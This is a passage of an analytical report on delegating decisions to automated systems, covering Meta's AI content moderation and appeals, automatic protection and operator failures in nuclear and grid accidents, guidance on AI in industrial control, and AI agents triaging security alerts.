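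The kind of content matters as well. In its March announcement, Meta reported that an early system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later average gain of 13% covers similar work, the models must do much less well on other kinds of content. They might be barely better than people, or worse, at judging satire or hate speech. A platform could use the models for solicitation and keep people on the categories where the models are weaker, much like the conditional delegation described earlier.

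A useful test would also report how often experienced reviewers agree with one another. Meta says that before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Suppose two such reviewers agree on 95% of posts about drug sales but only 80% of posts that may be hate speech. A model that agrees with one of them on 80% of each type would do clearly worse than a second reviewer on drug sales, but about as well on hate speech. Many of its apparent mistakes on hate speech would be posts on which the reviewers themselves disagree.

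Changes in human judgement can alter published results even when users' behaviour stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this to improved reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples it uses for measurement. Meta now plans to use AI in this measurement as well. If the model used for measurement misreads the same posts as the model used for enforcement, those errors won't show up in the statistics unless people keep labelling part of the sample.

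According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), enforcement precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision normally means the share of removals that were correct, so about nine in 100 removals on Facebook were wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because nearly all content is harmless and stays up. The 0.1% figure describes the risk to an ordinary post, so precision is the better guide to whether a particular removal was correct.

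Neither figure separates the language models' decisions from those of older software or human reviewers, so they can't confirm the 13% claim. They do show that wrongful removals are common enough for appeals to matter.

### What Meta's employees describe

In June, the Financial Times quoted an insider who thought the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. The insider said the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users without telling the author. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) also reports internal criticism that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, and says the company rejected this criticism.

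The models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These decisions include many difficult cases, but the models can also learn the reviewers' habitual mistakes from them. Two reviewers, one after the other, misread the wampum belt post, and a model trained on enough similar decisions would probably misread it too.

In November, several employees gave the Guardian a bleaker account. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. One employee had tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. They said that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get a mistake corrected, and often couldn't even if they knew someone at the company.

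In Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), employees also explain that Meta combines language models with older algorithms that filter and classify posts. Thousands of constantly changing factors affect the result, so even staff often can't establish why a particular decision happened. Some employees thought this had helped the company draw attention away from disputed decisions about political content. They couldn't rule out political influence on the algorithms, but said it was hard to verify.

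Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless". It repeated the figures of 13% and 10%, which it had given the Financial Times in June, and added that users can appeal.

The employees spoke anonymously, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may notice the software's failures more than its successes. They also see the mistakes that reach them, not a random sample. Their accounts are therefore weak evidence against Meta's average, but better evidence about what they deal with directly, such as whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers when a colleague raises a case. Meta's reply doesn't address those points, because a model's score on test posts doesn't measure how quickly a user can reach someone who can restore an account.

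The employees also warned that fast software spreads a mistake further. Meta, for example, reported that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A single reviewer's mistakes could never have that effect across a platform. But engineers can fix a bug everywhere at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of reviewers.

### Counting documented cases

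Much of the public argument relies on a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship, particularly of material about reproductive health and LGBTQ people. Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025) reports that the group recorded 81 removals or severe restrictions of accounts in 2024 and 210 in 2025.

Reports disagree about how many cases in the first six months of 2026 were on Meta's platforms. Arab48 and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) give 657. Infobae, citing another site's description of the group's report, gives 514, out of 657 across all platforms in 44 countries. The lower figure is more likely to be right. A journalist could easily mistake the total for Meta's share, but it is hard to see where a separate figure of 514 would come from if all 657 cases were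 on Meta's platforms.

Even 514 cases in six months would be a steep rise from 210 in all of 2025, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of cases. Cooperativa describes the 2025 cases as account removals and serious restrictions, while taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen* describes a 2026 count that also includes individual posts and reduced visibility. The group has also become better known, so more people may report their cases to it.

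These counts don't give an error rate, because the group's records don't show how many decisions Meta made or how many of them were wrong. According to taz, people usually contact Repro Uncensored after Meta has rejected their appeal, so the records leave out most mistakes that Meta corrected quickly. Some recorded restrictions may not be mistakes. For example, Arab48 reports that Instagram restricted or removed accounts supporting Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, shortly before an election. Meta said that most account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. In other cases, a person rather than software may have made the error.

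Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta estimated more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is over half a million a day, compared with 514 documented cases in six months. The trend in documented cases doesn't show whether Meta's error rate is rising or falling.

The reported cases are more informative about what happens to people after a removal. Of 296 cases from early 2026 in which the user reported appealing, only 98 had a documented reply, and nobody knows how many of those replies came from a person. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes similar findings from the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, which submitted 2,828 appeals to Meta on behalf of users between 2021 and 2025. Nearly half received no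 response. These cases were not a random sample either, but 7amleh sent enough appeals to be a fairly good source on how often it gets a reply.

### How often appeals succeed

A high success rate on appeal can mean that a platform makes many mistakes or that it is good at correcting them. A low rate is equally ambiguous. According to the figures given earlier, TikTok reinstated about 4.8% of the videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, and YouTube restored about 1.4% of its removals after appeals in spring 2020. TikTok may have made more mistakes, or it may have found a larger share of them. Meta's estimate that 9% of removals on Facebook are wrong isn't comparable with either figure, because it is meant to include uncorrected mistakes.

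In the hateful conduct pages of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta explains that restored posts include mistakes it found without an appeal. Dividing restored posts by appealed posts would therefore overstate how often appeals succeed. The European Commission's count of reversals under the Digital Services Act is also limited as a measure of accuracy, because it doesn't show how many wrongful decisions remained.

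Independent bodies that settle disputes under that law provide another check on platforms' decisions. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, published figures for the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases whose content it could examine, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*. This is somewhat higher than the 52% reported earlier for dispute bodies across the EU.

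The 59% rate of disagreement doesn't show that platforms err more than half the time, because users choose which cases to bring and are more likely to bring those they expect to win. The platforms also failed to provide the relevant content in 72% of more than 10,000 reports. The true rate of disagreement would be higher than 59% if they mostly withheld content in cases they expected to lose, but it could be lower if the missing cases were mostly clear violations.

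The Centre could review hardly any account bans because Meta provided relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, or about 2%. Its staff have the independence and competence to judge a ban but usually lack the evidence. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, so it can't compel a platform to restore an account, and it has no consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions.

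The Centre also reviewed more than 1,400 complaints about alleged hate speech that a platform had left up. In over two-thirds of its decisions, it concluded that the platform had failed to enforce its own policies. TikTok had left up 83% of the potential hate speech, Instagram 74%, Facebook 61% and YouTube 58%. Users selected these cases too, so the percentages are not a reliable ranking of the platforms. They do show that platforms other than Meta's also leave content up by mistake, and that an appeals process designed only for authors would overlook the people a post attacks.

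A survey avoids some of this selection because it also reaches people who never complained. Lupa.cz's *Za poslední rok byl ze sociálních sítí smazán obsah osmi procentům Čechů* describes Czech research in which 8% of respondents said social networks had deleted their content in the past year. Half of these people appealed, and 14% of those who appealed succeeded, so about 7% of those affected got a decision reversed. Many of the deletions may have been correct, and respondents may misremember, but an estimate of how many mistakes appeals correct has to include the half who never appealed.

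### Permanent account bans

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that a ban can cost a small business its income and cut other users off from their friends and photographs. He adds that users often find the appeal process opaque, impractical or unavailable.

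Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell, and it couldn't have people examine them all. Meta (2026) reports acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. If each reviewer checked 400 accounts a day, checking them all would take about 30,000 reviewers. Most of that work would be pointless if the accounts were obvious fakes, so the company has to choose which bans a person should review.

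*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, issued in June 2026, was the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent ban. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third made a sexual allegation against her. The Board agreed with Meta that the threats justified a permanent ban, even though the account did not yet have enough strikes for automatic removal.

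The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached the decision. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed only the post containing the sexual allegation. It identified the threats and banned the account only after her second complaint. A target without such contacts might never have reached anyone who could help. The case is partly a warning that human reviewers can miss violations.

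The case also shows the harm of having too few penalties. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram this only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board thought a suspension from posting might change a user's behaviour, and that a long but temporary suspension could be a proportionate response to some severe violations. Mistakes would also do less harm, because a wrongly suspended user would at least get the account back.

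The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its requirements. Many people complained that they had lost accounts after being wrongly accused of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. These comments come from people with a grievance, and the Board calls the reports about appeals anecdotal, but they are hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on such appeals. According to taz, Meta has said that it checks appeals automatically. Both statements could be true if software handles most appeals and only a few reach a person for a final decision.

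The Board says an appeal isn't effective if it runs the same decision through the same automated process with the same information. It advises platforms to let users explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and to tell them what part automation played. Better AI can help assess these explanations, but the Board wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially when a single alleged violation leads to a ban.

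It is hard to decide what counts as an edge case that needs human review. If the software refers only the cases it is uncertain about, a harmless family photograph that it scores 0.99 as abuse will never reach a person, even though the user urgently needs human review. A platform could also send an appeal to a person when the user's explanation conflicts with the software's reason for the ban, or when the account has a long history without violations. Some abusers would exploit these rules by writing plausible explanations, so the platform would have to check how many of these appeals were justified.

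The decision was a pilot, and the Board offered principles rather than formal recommendations. The Board still has no general power to hear appeals from banned users. Those users depend on whatever review the platform provides, unless they live somewhere with an outside dispute body that can obtain the evidence.

### Accuracy and appeal together

Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 1,000 posts and appeals correct half of these mistakes, leaving 500 posts wrongly removed. The platform then switches to a model that wrongly removes 870, which is 13% fewer. But it also cuts the staff who handle appeals, and corrects only a fifth of the mistakes. That leaves 696, so more posts stay wrongly removed even though the model made fewer mistakes than the reviewers.

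The platform could have tolerated a small decline in its appeals process. With 870 mistakes, it would need to correct at least 42.5% on appeal to leave no more than 500 uncorrected. Below that rate, people whose posts were wrongly removed would lose more from the weaker appeals process than they gain from better first decisions.

People targeted by harmful posts may see it differently. Suppose the human reviewers also correctly removed 10,000 posts, and the model finds 10% more violations, or 11,000. The new arrangement then removes 1,000 more harmful posts but also makes 196 more lasting wrongful removals. Even with the weaker appeals, people should prefer it unless they consider a lasting wrongful removal more than about five times as bad as a missed violation. That ratio is high for an ordinary post but may be reasonable for a permanent ban.

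The platform can also keep the model and improve the appeals process. Suppose two in five of the 870 wronged users appeal and half of those 348 appeals succeed, which is one way to arrive at the correction rate of a fifth. Suppose also that 4% of the 11,000 users whose posts broke the rules appeal, adding another 440. Of these 788 appeals, 44% concern a mistake, compared with about 7% of all the model's removals. A model that repeated its first decisions on appeal would be wrong in all 348 of those cases.

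A person who gets one appeal in five wrong would do much better, even though she might be less accurate than the model across all posts. She would restore 278 of the wrongly removed posts and 88 harmful ones. Uncorrected wrongful removals would fall from 696 to 592. It therefore makes sense for a platform to assign appeals to people it no longer needs for first decisions, provided that they don't make the same mistakes as the model.

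Even so, 592 is more than the 500 that remained under the old arrangement, because three in five wronged users never appealed. To get back to 500 with the same reviewer, the platform would need about 53% of wronged users to appeal. It would have to tell users promptly what it had removed and why, and give those who had lost their accounts a way to respond.

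## Automatic protection and human operators in physical plants

A platform can restore a wrongly removed post days later, but a short circuit on a power line must be cut off within a fraction of a second, before the current damages equipment or the disturbance spreads. No operator can respond that fast, so engineers leave that decision to protective relays.

Automatic load shedding exists for a similar reason. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the frequency falls even faster. At preset frequencies, load shedding cuts off blocks of customers that engineers chose in advance, until supply and demand match again.

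A nuclear reactor also trips, or shuts itself down, when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for approval. An unnecessary trip loses the owner some output, while a missed one could let the fuel melt. In the terms used earlier, b is far larger than a, and even a short delay can add most of b to the cost of asking a person.

These decisions suit machines for another reason besides speed. Each depends on a few measurements, and engineers can work out the correct response beforehand.

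### What people keep

People set the limits, and they also decide when to switch protection off. For example, a technician may need to bypass a sensor to test it without stopping the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned about the risk of such bypasses in *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978). In two events, staff had overridden a signal so that they could ventilate the sealed building around a reactor during normal operation. This also unintentionally disabled the automatic closing of the ventilation valves, and no continuous indication showed that it was off. A bypass is safer if someone has to authorise it for a limited time and operators in the control room can see that it is in place.

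Restarting is usually a human decision too, because someone must establish that the original danger has gone. In 1980 the NRC accepted a design change that kept safety equipment in its emergency mode when an operator reset the signal that had activated it, so that a reset would no longer undo the protection by accident.

The hardest job left to people is handling events the designers didn't foresee. Three accidents show how operators can fail at it even when they have the formal authority to act.

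### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week later, gives a preliminary chronology. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically 9 to 12 seconds after the pumps failed. The valve should have closed again almost at once but stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically triggered emergency water injection. Operators stopped one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and a second at about ten and a half.

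They had reasons for doing so. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and no instrument measured the water level around the core. Staff inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. It was high and rising, so they thought the system had too much water, but steam elsewhere in the pipes was making the reading misleading.

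The operators restarted some injection within a minute or two but then ran it only intermittently. They later turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and the core started to overheat between 1.75 and 2 hours into the accident. They closed off the leaking valve after about 2.3 hours.

The automatic system had responded correctly to low pressure, but the operators cut back the injection because they saw a high level. If they had left it running, the core would probably have stayed covered. Automation also contributed to the radioactive release, however. A transfer pump started automatically and moved highly radioactive water out of the sealed reactor building, and gas from that water was the main source of the release. The release was small and had no detectable effects on health.

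The NRC first told operators of similar reactors not to override automatic safety features. Nine days later, its *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), addressed to plants with Westinghouse reactors, allowed an exception if leaving those features running would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. It also required operators to use specific conditions, rather than a general impression, to decide when to stop injection. One condition was that the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. The bulletin also told operators to no longer act on a single reading when they could check another.

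The same bulletin also made operators responsible for starting injection when the automatic system might not. At some plants, injection started automatically only if both the pressure and the pressurizer level were low, so the low pressure and high level seen at Three Mile Island would not have triggered it. The NRC told those plants to change the logic so that low pressure was enough, and told operators to start injection by hand at the pressure limit, whatever the level. Operators therefore had less freedom to stop injection and a stricter duty to start it, which makes sense if injecting unnecessarily does much less harm than failing to inject when needed.

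### The 2003 blackout

Operators at Three Mile Island misread what was wrong while alarms were ringing. The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio, where operators heard no alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong. It spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stalled shortly after 14:14. When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup, but the alarm program remained stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the main server at 15:08. They believed they had fixed the problem but hadn't checked with the control room, and the alarms still didn't work.

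The operators had some clues that their alarms had failed. A neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines because the computer had stopped updating them. But the operators used their outdated information to discount outside warnings. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry body for grid reliability, found that they took more than 90 minutes to suspect the failure.

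This was an omission error like those in the flight experiments, but the remedy was less obvious. The monitoring system still collected valid readings for most of the afternoon. To use them without alarms, operators would have had to scan many displays continuously, and they didn't know they needed to. FirstEnergy could have installed a separate alarm that sounded whenever the main alarm software stopped working, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that the company had none.

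MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability across the region, provided a second safeguard with a program that assessed the grid every five minutes. An analyst there turned off the program's automatic trigger, fixed the fault he had been investigating, then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch. Colleagues found the mistake at about 14:40, but incorrect data about another power line kept the program from working properly for most of the next hour.

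After FirstEnergy lost a major line at 15:05, its grid could no longer safely withstand some further failures. By about 15:46, the only action that might have prevented the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Only people had the authority to cut part of the area's supply to save the rest, but they didn't know there was a decision to make, and nobody tried. At 16:06 another major line failed, and relays then disconnected lines and generators across a wide area to protect each piece of equipment from damage.

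### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a collapse too fast for any operator to stop. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, conducted the official investigation.

The problem was high voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some of the power, called reactive power, moves back and forth without doing useful work, and the voltage rises if equipment doesn't absorb enough of it. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

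Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how operators helped create the conditions for the collapse while solving another problem. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range when it began to rise quickly at 12:32.

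| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with a loss of 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnected, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
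| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnected |

Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. Load shedding then started as planned in both countries, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency, so it couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

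Some of the protection was also badly set. The panel found generators that disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some that did so without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The relays followed their settings, which people had chosen or left at the manufacturer's defaults long before anyone could see the consequences.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, and the processing this required took too long. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. Operators had 24 seconds between the first major disconnection and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France.

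The operators therefore had real control mostly in the minutes and hours before the collapse, when they could still prepare the grid for a rapid rise in voltage. Even then, they lacked some of the information they needed. According to pv magazine, the final report found that they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were providing.

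The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, disputes how much its equipment contributed to the blackout. In June 2025, it said that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to control the voltage as the rules required. It argued that reactors are the wrong tool to compensate for that kind of failure. The panel also found that some conventional generators had fallen short, but it included the manual switching of reactors among the causes. Both accounts can be right, since a reactor can work correctly but be connected too late.

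The panel members listed in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and none came from generating companies. This is some reason for caution about the panel's criticism of generators. Its criticism of manually switched reactors is harder to dismiss, because many panel members work for companies that run such equipment.

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. By the earlier calculation, this is a good decision to delegate because connecting a reactor is easy to reverse and waiting can be disastrous. The controllers would still need careful settings, because one that reacted to every swing during an oscillation might make the oscillation worse.

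People had much more to do after the power went out. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, and crews had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Telephone failures at generators and local distribution companies slowed them down. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day. No preset rule could have determined the whole restart sequence, because it depended on which stations started and which small, isolated sections of the grid stayed stable.

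### Why trust in a relay doesn't carry over to a learned model

The relays and trips in these accidents follow rules that engineers wrote. An engineer can test a pressure trip by feeding it readings just above and just below its limit. She can also work out what happens if a sensor fails, and add spare sensors so that one failure doesn't disable the trip.

A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, so there may be no written rule for engineers to check, and they have to rely much more on how it performs in tests. Suppose a plant will accept a protection system that fails in no more than one emergency in 1,000. If engineers can't verify the system's logic directly, they need to see it handle about 3,000 representative emergencies without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the standard, but a plant might have only one real emergency a year.

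Simulation can supply thousands of emergencies, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones. The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so a simulator built from past blackouts would probably not have included it. Retraining a model also weakens the evidence gathered on the old version, because the new one may behave differently. Even without retraining, a model can lose accuracy as a plant's equipment and products change.

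A relay's long record of success is therefore little evidence of how a learned model installed in the same cabinet will perform. But fixed logic doesn't deserve trust just because a person wrote it. FirstEnergy's alarm program was ordinary software, and it stalled. The Spanish generators had simple protection with the wrong settings. A test can show that a device follows its specification, but someone still has to ask whether the specification is right for the whole system.

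One solution is to put a fixed safety system around a learned controller. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers using non-AI safety functions around equipment controlled by AI. For example, a model might set a pump's speed to save energy, while an independent device stops the pump if the pressure gets too high. The plant can then tolerate more mistakes from the model. However, the device protects only against the hazards its designers planned for, and a model could stay within every limit while using up the safety margin. Spain's grid was within its permitted voltage range shortly before it collapsed.

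### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, together with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and sorts their established and possible uses by layer of control.

| Layer | Examples of AI use |
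|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators (level 0) | Provide data for training models and spotting unusual readings |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| Operators' screens (level 2) | Detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| Whole site (level 3) | Predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations |
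| Business networks (levels 4 and 5) | Use language models and agents to improve office work, and analyse data exported from the plant |

Predictive models typically belong on levels 0 to 3 and language models on the business networks. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It is unclear which other models "such as" covers, but it can't cover every learned model near a safety function, because the agencies' table includes small models that help keep equipment in a safe state.

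The guidance's fourth principle, on oversight and failure, is based on the position that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which means using systems that have to work correctly to prevent physical harm. Under it, operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on one, record inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. The records should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Investigators could then tell after an accident whether a person or a model had changed a setting.

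The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, but they treat advice and control differently. Staff can handle a model's maintenance recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes, but when a model directly influences control, a problem may escalate before anyone notices. The agencies therefore suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in.

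They also want operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model makes 1,000 checks a day and one involves a real fault. If the model catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks, it will produce about 11 alarms a day, and only about 8% of them will be real. An operator could reasonably start to ignore it, even though its error rates look low.

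The fourth principle also says that AI should fail without disrupting critical operations. Staff need to know how to bypass or replace it, and the plant's safety procedures and cyberattack response plans should cover possible AI failures. Elsewhere, the agencies advise operators to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

That fallback works only if people can still run the plant. The guidance warns that operators may lose manual skills, as Bainbridge feared, and recommends training them to check a model against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses. Such training would have helped at Three Mile Island, where operators relied too heavily on one indirect reading. The guidance doesn't specify how often staff should practise, so a company could nominally comply by giving one short course.

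The agencies recommend testing the model first on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. A simulator tests the model only against faults its designers included. In production, the model also has to cope with worn sensors, unfinished repairs and operators who are busy with something else. A company could add an intermediate stage in which the model receives live data but controls nothing, and staff compare its recommendations with what operators did. A year of this without an emergency would reveal a lot about false alarms but very little about how the model would perform in an emergency.

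### Whether a person can take over in time

Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", in which a plant uses either full automation or one of the forms of human control described earlier, depending mainly on how serious a mistake would be and how quickly a response is needed. Software that acts alone on very fast tasks still needs other safeguards. More autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

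The proposal is conceptual. It draws on standards, law and research on crises, and no trial has tested whether plants using it have fewer accidents. Its main advantage over a general demand for human oversight is that an operator can test whether control would pass to a person in time. That person must be able to notice the problem, understand it and act before serious harm occurs.

By that test, people failed to take over in all three accidents, for different reasons. At Three Mile Island, operators had well over an hour and a half before the core began to overheat, but took 2.3 hours to understand the leak and close it off. In Ohio, they had about 40 minutes after the loss of the first major line before it may have been too late, but didn't know their alarms had failed. In Spain, switching reactors by hand took longer than the collapse. A rule based only on the speed of the process would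 have identified the problem in Spain but missed the other two.

Judging the consequences is also hard because small effects can add up. One rooftop solar system that disconnects itself has almost no effect on a national grid, but in Spain many small systems disconnected at around the same time and together made the imbalance worse. A company or regulator therefore has to consider what happens if every device with the same rule acts at once.

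The two criteria conflict when a mistake would be disastrous and nobody has time to approve the action. In those cases, a learned model is hard to justify as the only protection because engineers can't test it on enough real emergencies. Simple automatic protection with well-chosen limits is usually the best option. If engineers can't make that reliable enough, Bainbridge's advice not to build the plant still applies.

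Unexpected events are difficult for both AI and people. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command because AI may fail when conditions differ from its training data, but they accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgement. If a model hands over control only when it can no longer handle the situation, the operator gets the hardest case with the least warning. Plants could run unannounced simulator drills and record how long crews take to understand the situation, as well as how quickly they act. If crews regularly need ten minutes to understand it and the equipment will fail in five, the plant should treat that decision as fully automatic, even if its manual names a person who can override it.

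## Who may cut off a network during a cyberattack

Engineers can often estimate how quickly equipment will fail, but an intruder chooses how fast to move and may speed up after noticing a response. A company therefore has to decide who may act against an attack before it knows how much time they will have.

Much of the response to a cyberattack is containment, which means isolating accounts, machines or networks to stop an intrusion from spreading. The table lists the main decisions roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse, except that dismissing an alert is listed next to raising one.

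| Decision | How to reverse it | Who suffers if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Close it | An analyst, who loses some time |
| Dismiss an alert | Reopen it, if anyone looks again | Everyone the intruder goes on to harm |
| Block an internet address | Unblock it, usually within seconds | Anyone with a legitimate reason to use that address |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | One employee, or a whole process that relies on the account |
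| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Its users, and any system that needs its data |
| Separate OT from the business network | Reconnect it after checking both sides | Staff who need data from the plant, and customers if the plant can't run alone |
| Stop the physical service | Restart it, perhaps over several days | Customers and everyone who depends on them |

The target can matter more than the type of action. Disabling a clerk's account is a nuisance, but disabling the control-room operator's account in an emergency could lock her out of the controls. Isolating an office laptop does little harm, but isolating a server that feeds the control room can do much more, as the earlier calculation showed. A rule about what software may do on its own therefore has to name the machines and accounts as well as the action.

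IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) reports similar advice from Sasha Slankamenac of the consultancy Dariel. He would let software isolate a single machine with little or no approval, but give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or have wider effects. He suggests that a company's leaders might accept that one or two percent of immediate actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

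The 98% figure is his illustration, and it is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a real attack and the software catches 90% of attacks. For 98% of its isolations to be correct, it can wrongly cut off a network in only about one of every 54,000 harmless events.

### Dismissing an alert

Dismissing a real alert lets the intruder carry on, and it may be the last time anyone considers the evidence. The dismissal looks harmless because nothing stops working.

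Companies can now give much of this sorting, known as triage, to AI agents, programs built around a language model that plan and carry out steps on their own. According to Slankamenac, an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before judging a case. An agent can do much of the gathering, group related alerts and close the obvious false ones. MeriTalk cites a figure from Elastic, a security software vendor, that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from disconnected tools.

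These claims are about time, and a tool can save a lot of time while missing attacks. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which five are real, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 21 analysts. An agent that dismisses 900 leaves enough work for about two. If 99.9% of its dismissals are correct, it still dismisses an average of 0.9 real attacks a day, or 18% of the total. The vendor could truthfully advertise this tool as saving 90% of analysts' time with 99.9% accurate dismissals.

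That might still be an improvement. A company with only two analysts would otherwise leave most of its alerts unread, and 21 tired analysts might miss more than 18% of attacks. To find out, the company would have to test the analysts and the agent separately and together, as described earlier, on alerts that include known attacks. The analysts would also need access to the original logs to notice evidence that the agent's summary left out.

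Checking a sample of dismissed alerts after the tool goes live is worthwhile but slow. If analysts in this example rechecked 45 of the 900 dismissals each day, they would find a wrongly dismissed attack about once every 22 days. They could estimate how often the tool wrongly dismisses attacks much sooner by planting simulated attacks among the alerts, as a platform can plant mistakes in a reviewer's queue.

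### The speed argument

The argument for letting software respond without human approval has four premises: attackers can do serious harm within minutes, people take longer than that to respond, a late response achieves little, and software can respond in time without doing more harm than it prevents.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, covers attack tools in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but let attackers move faster and pursue more targets. The alert does not say how many incidents there were or how long the intrusions took.

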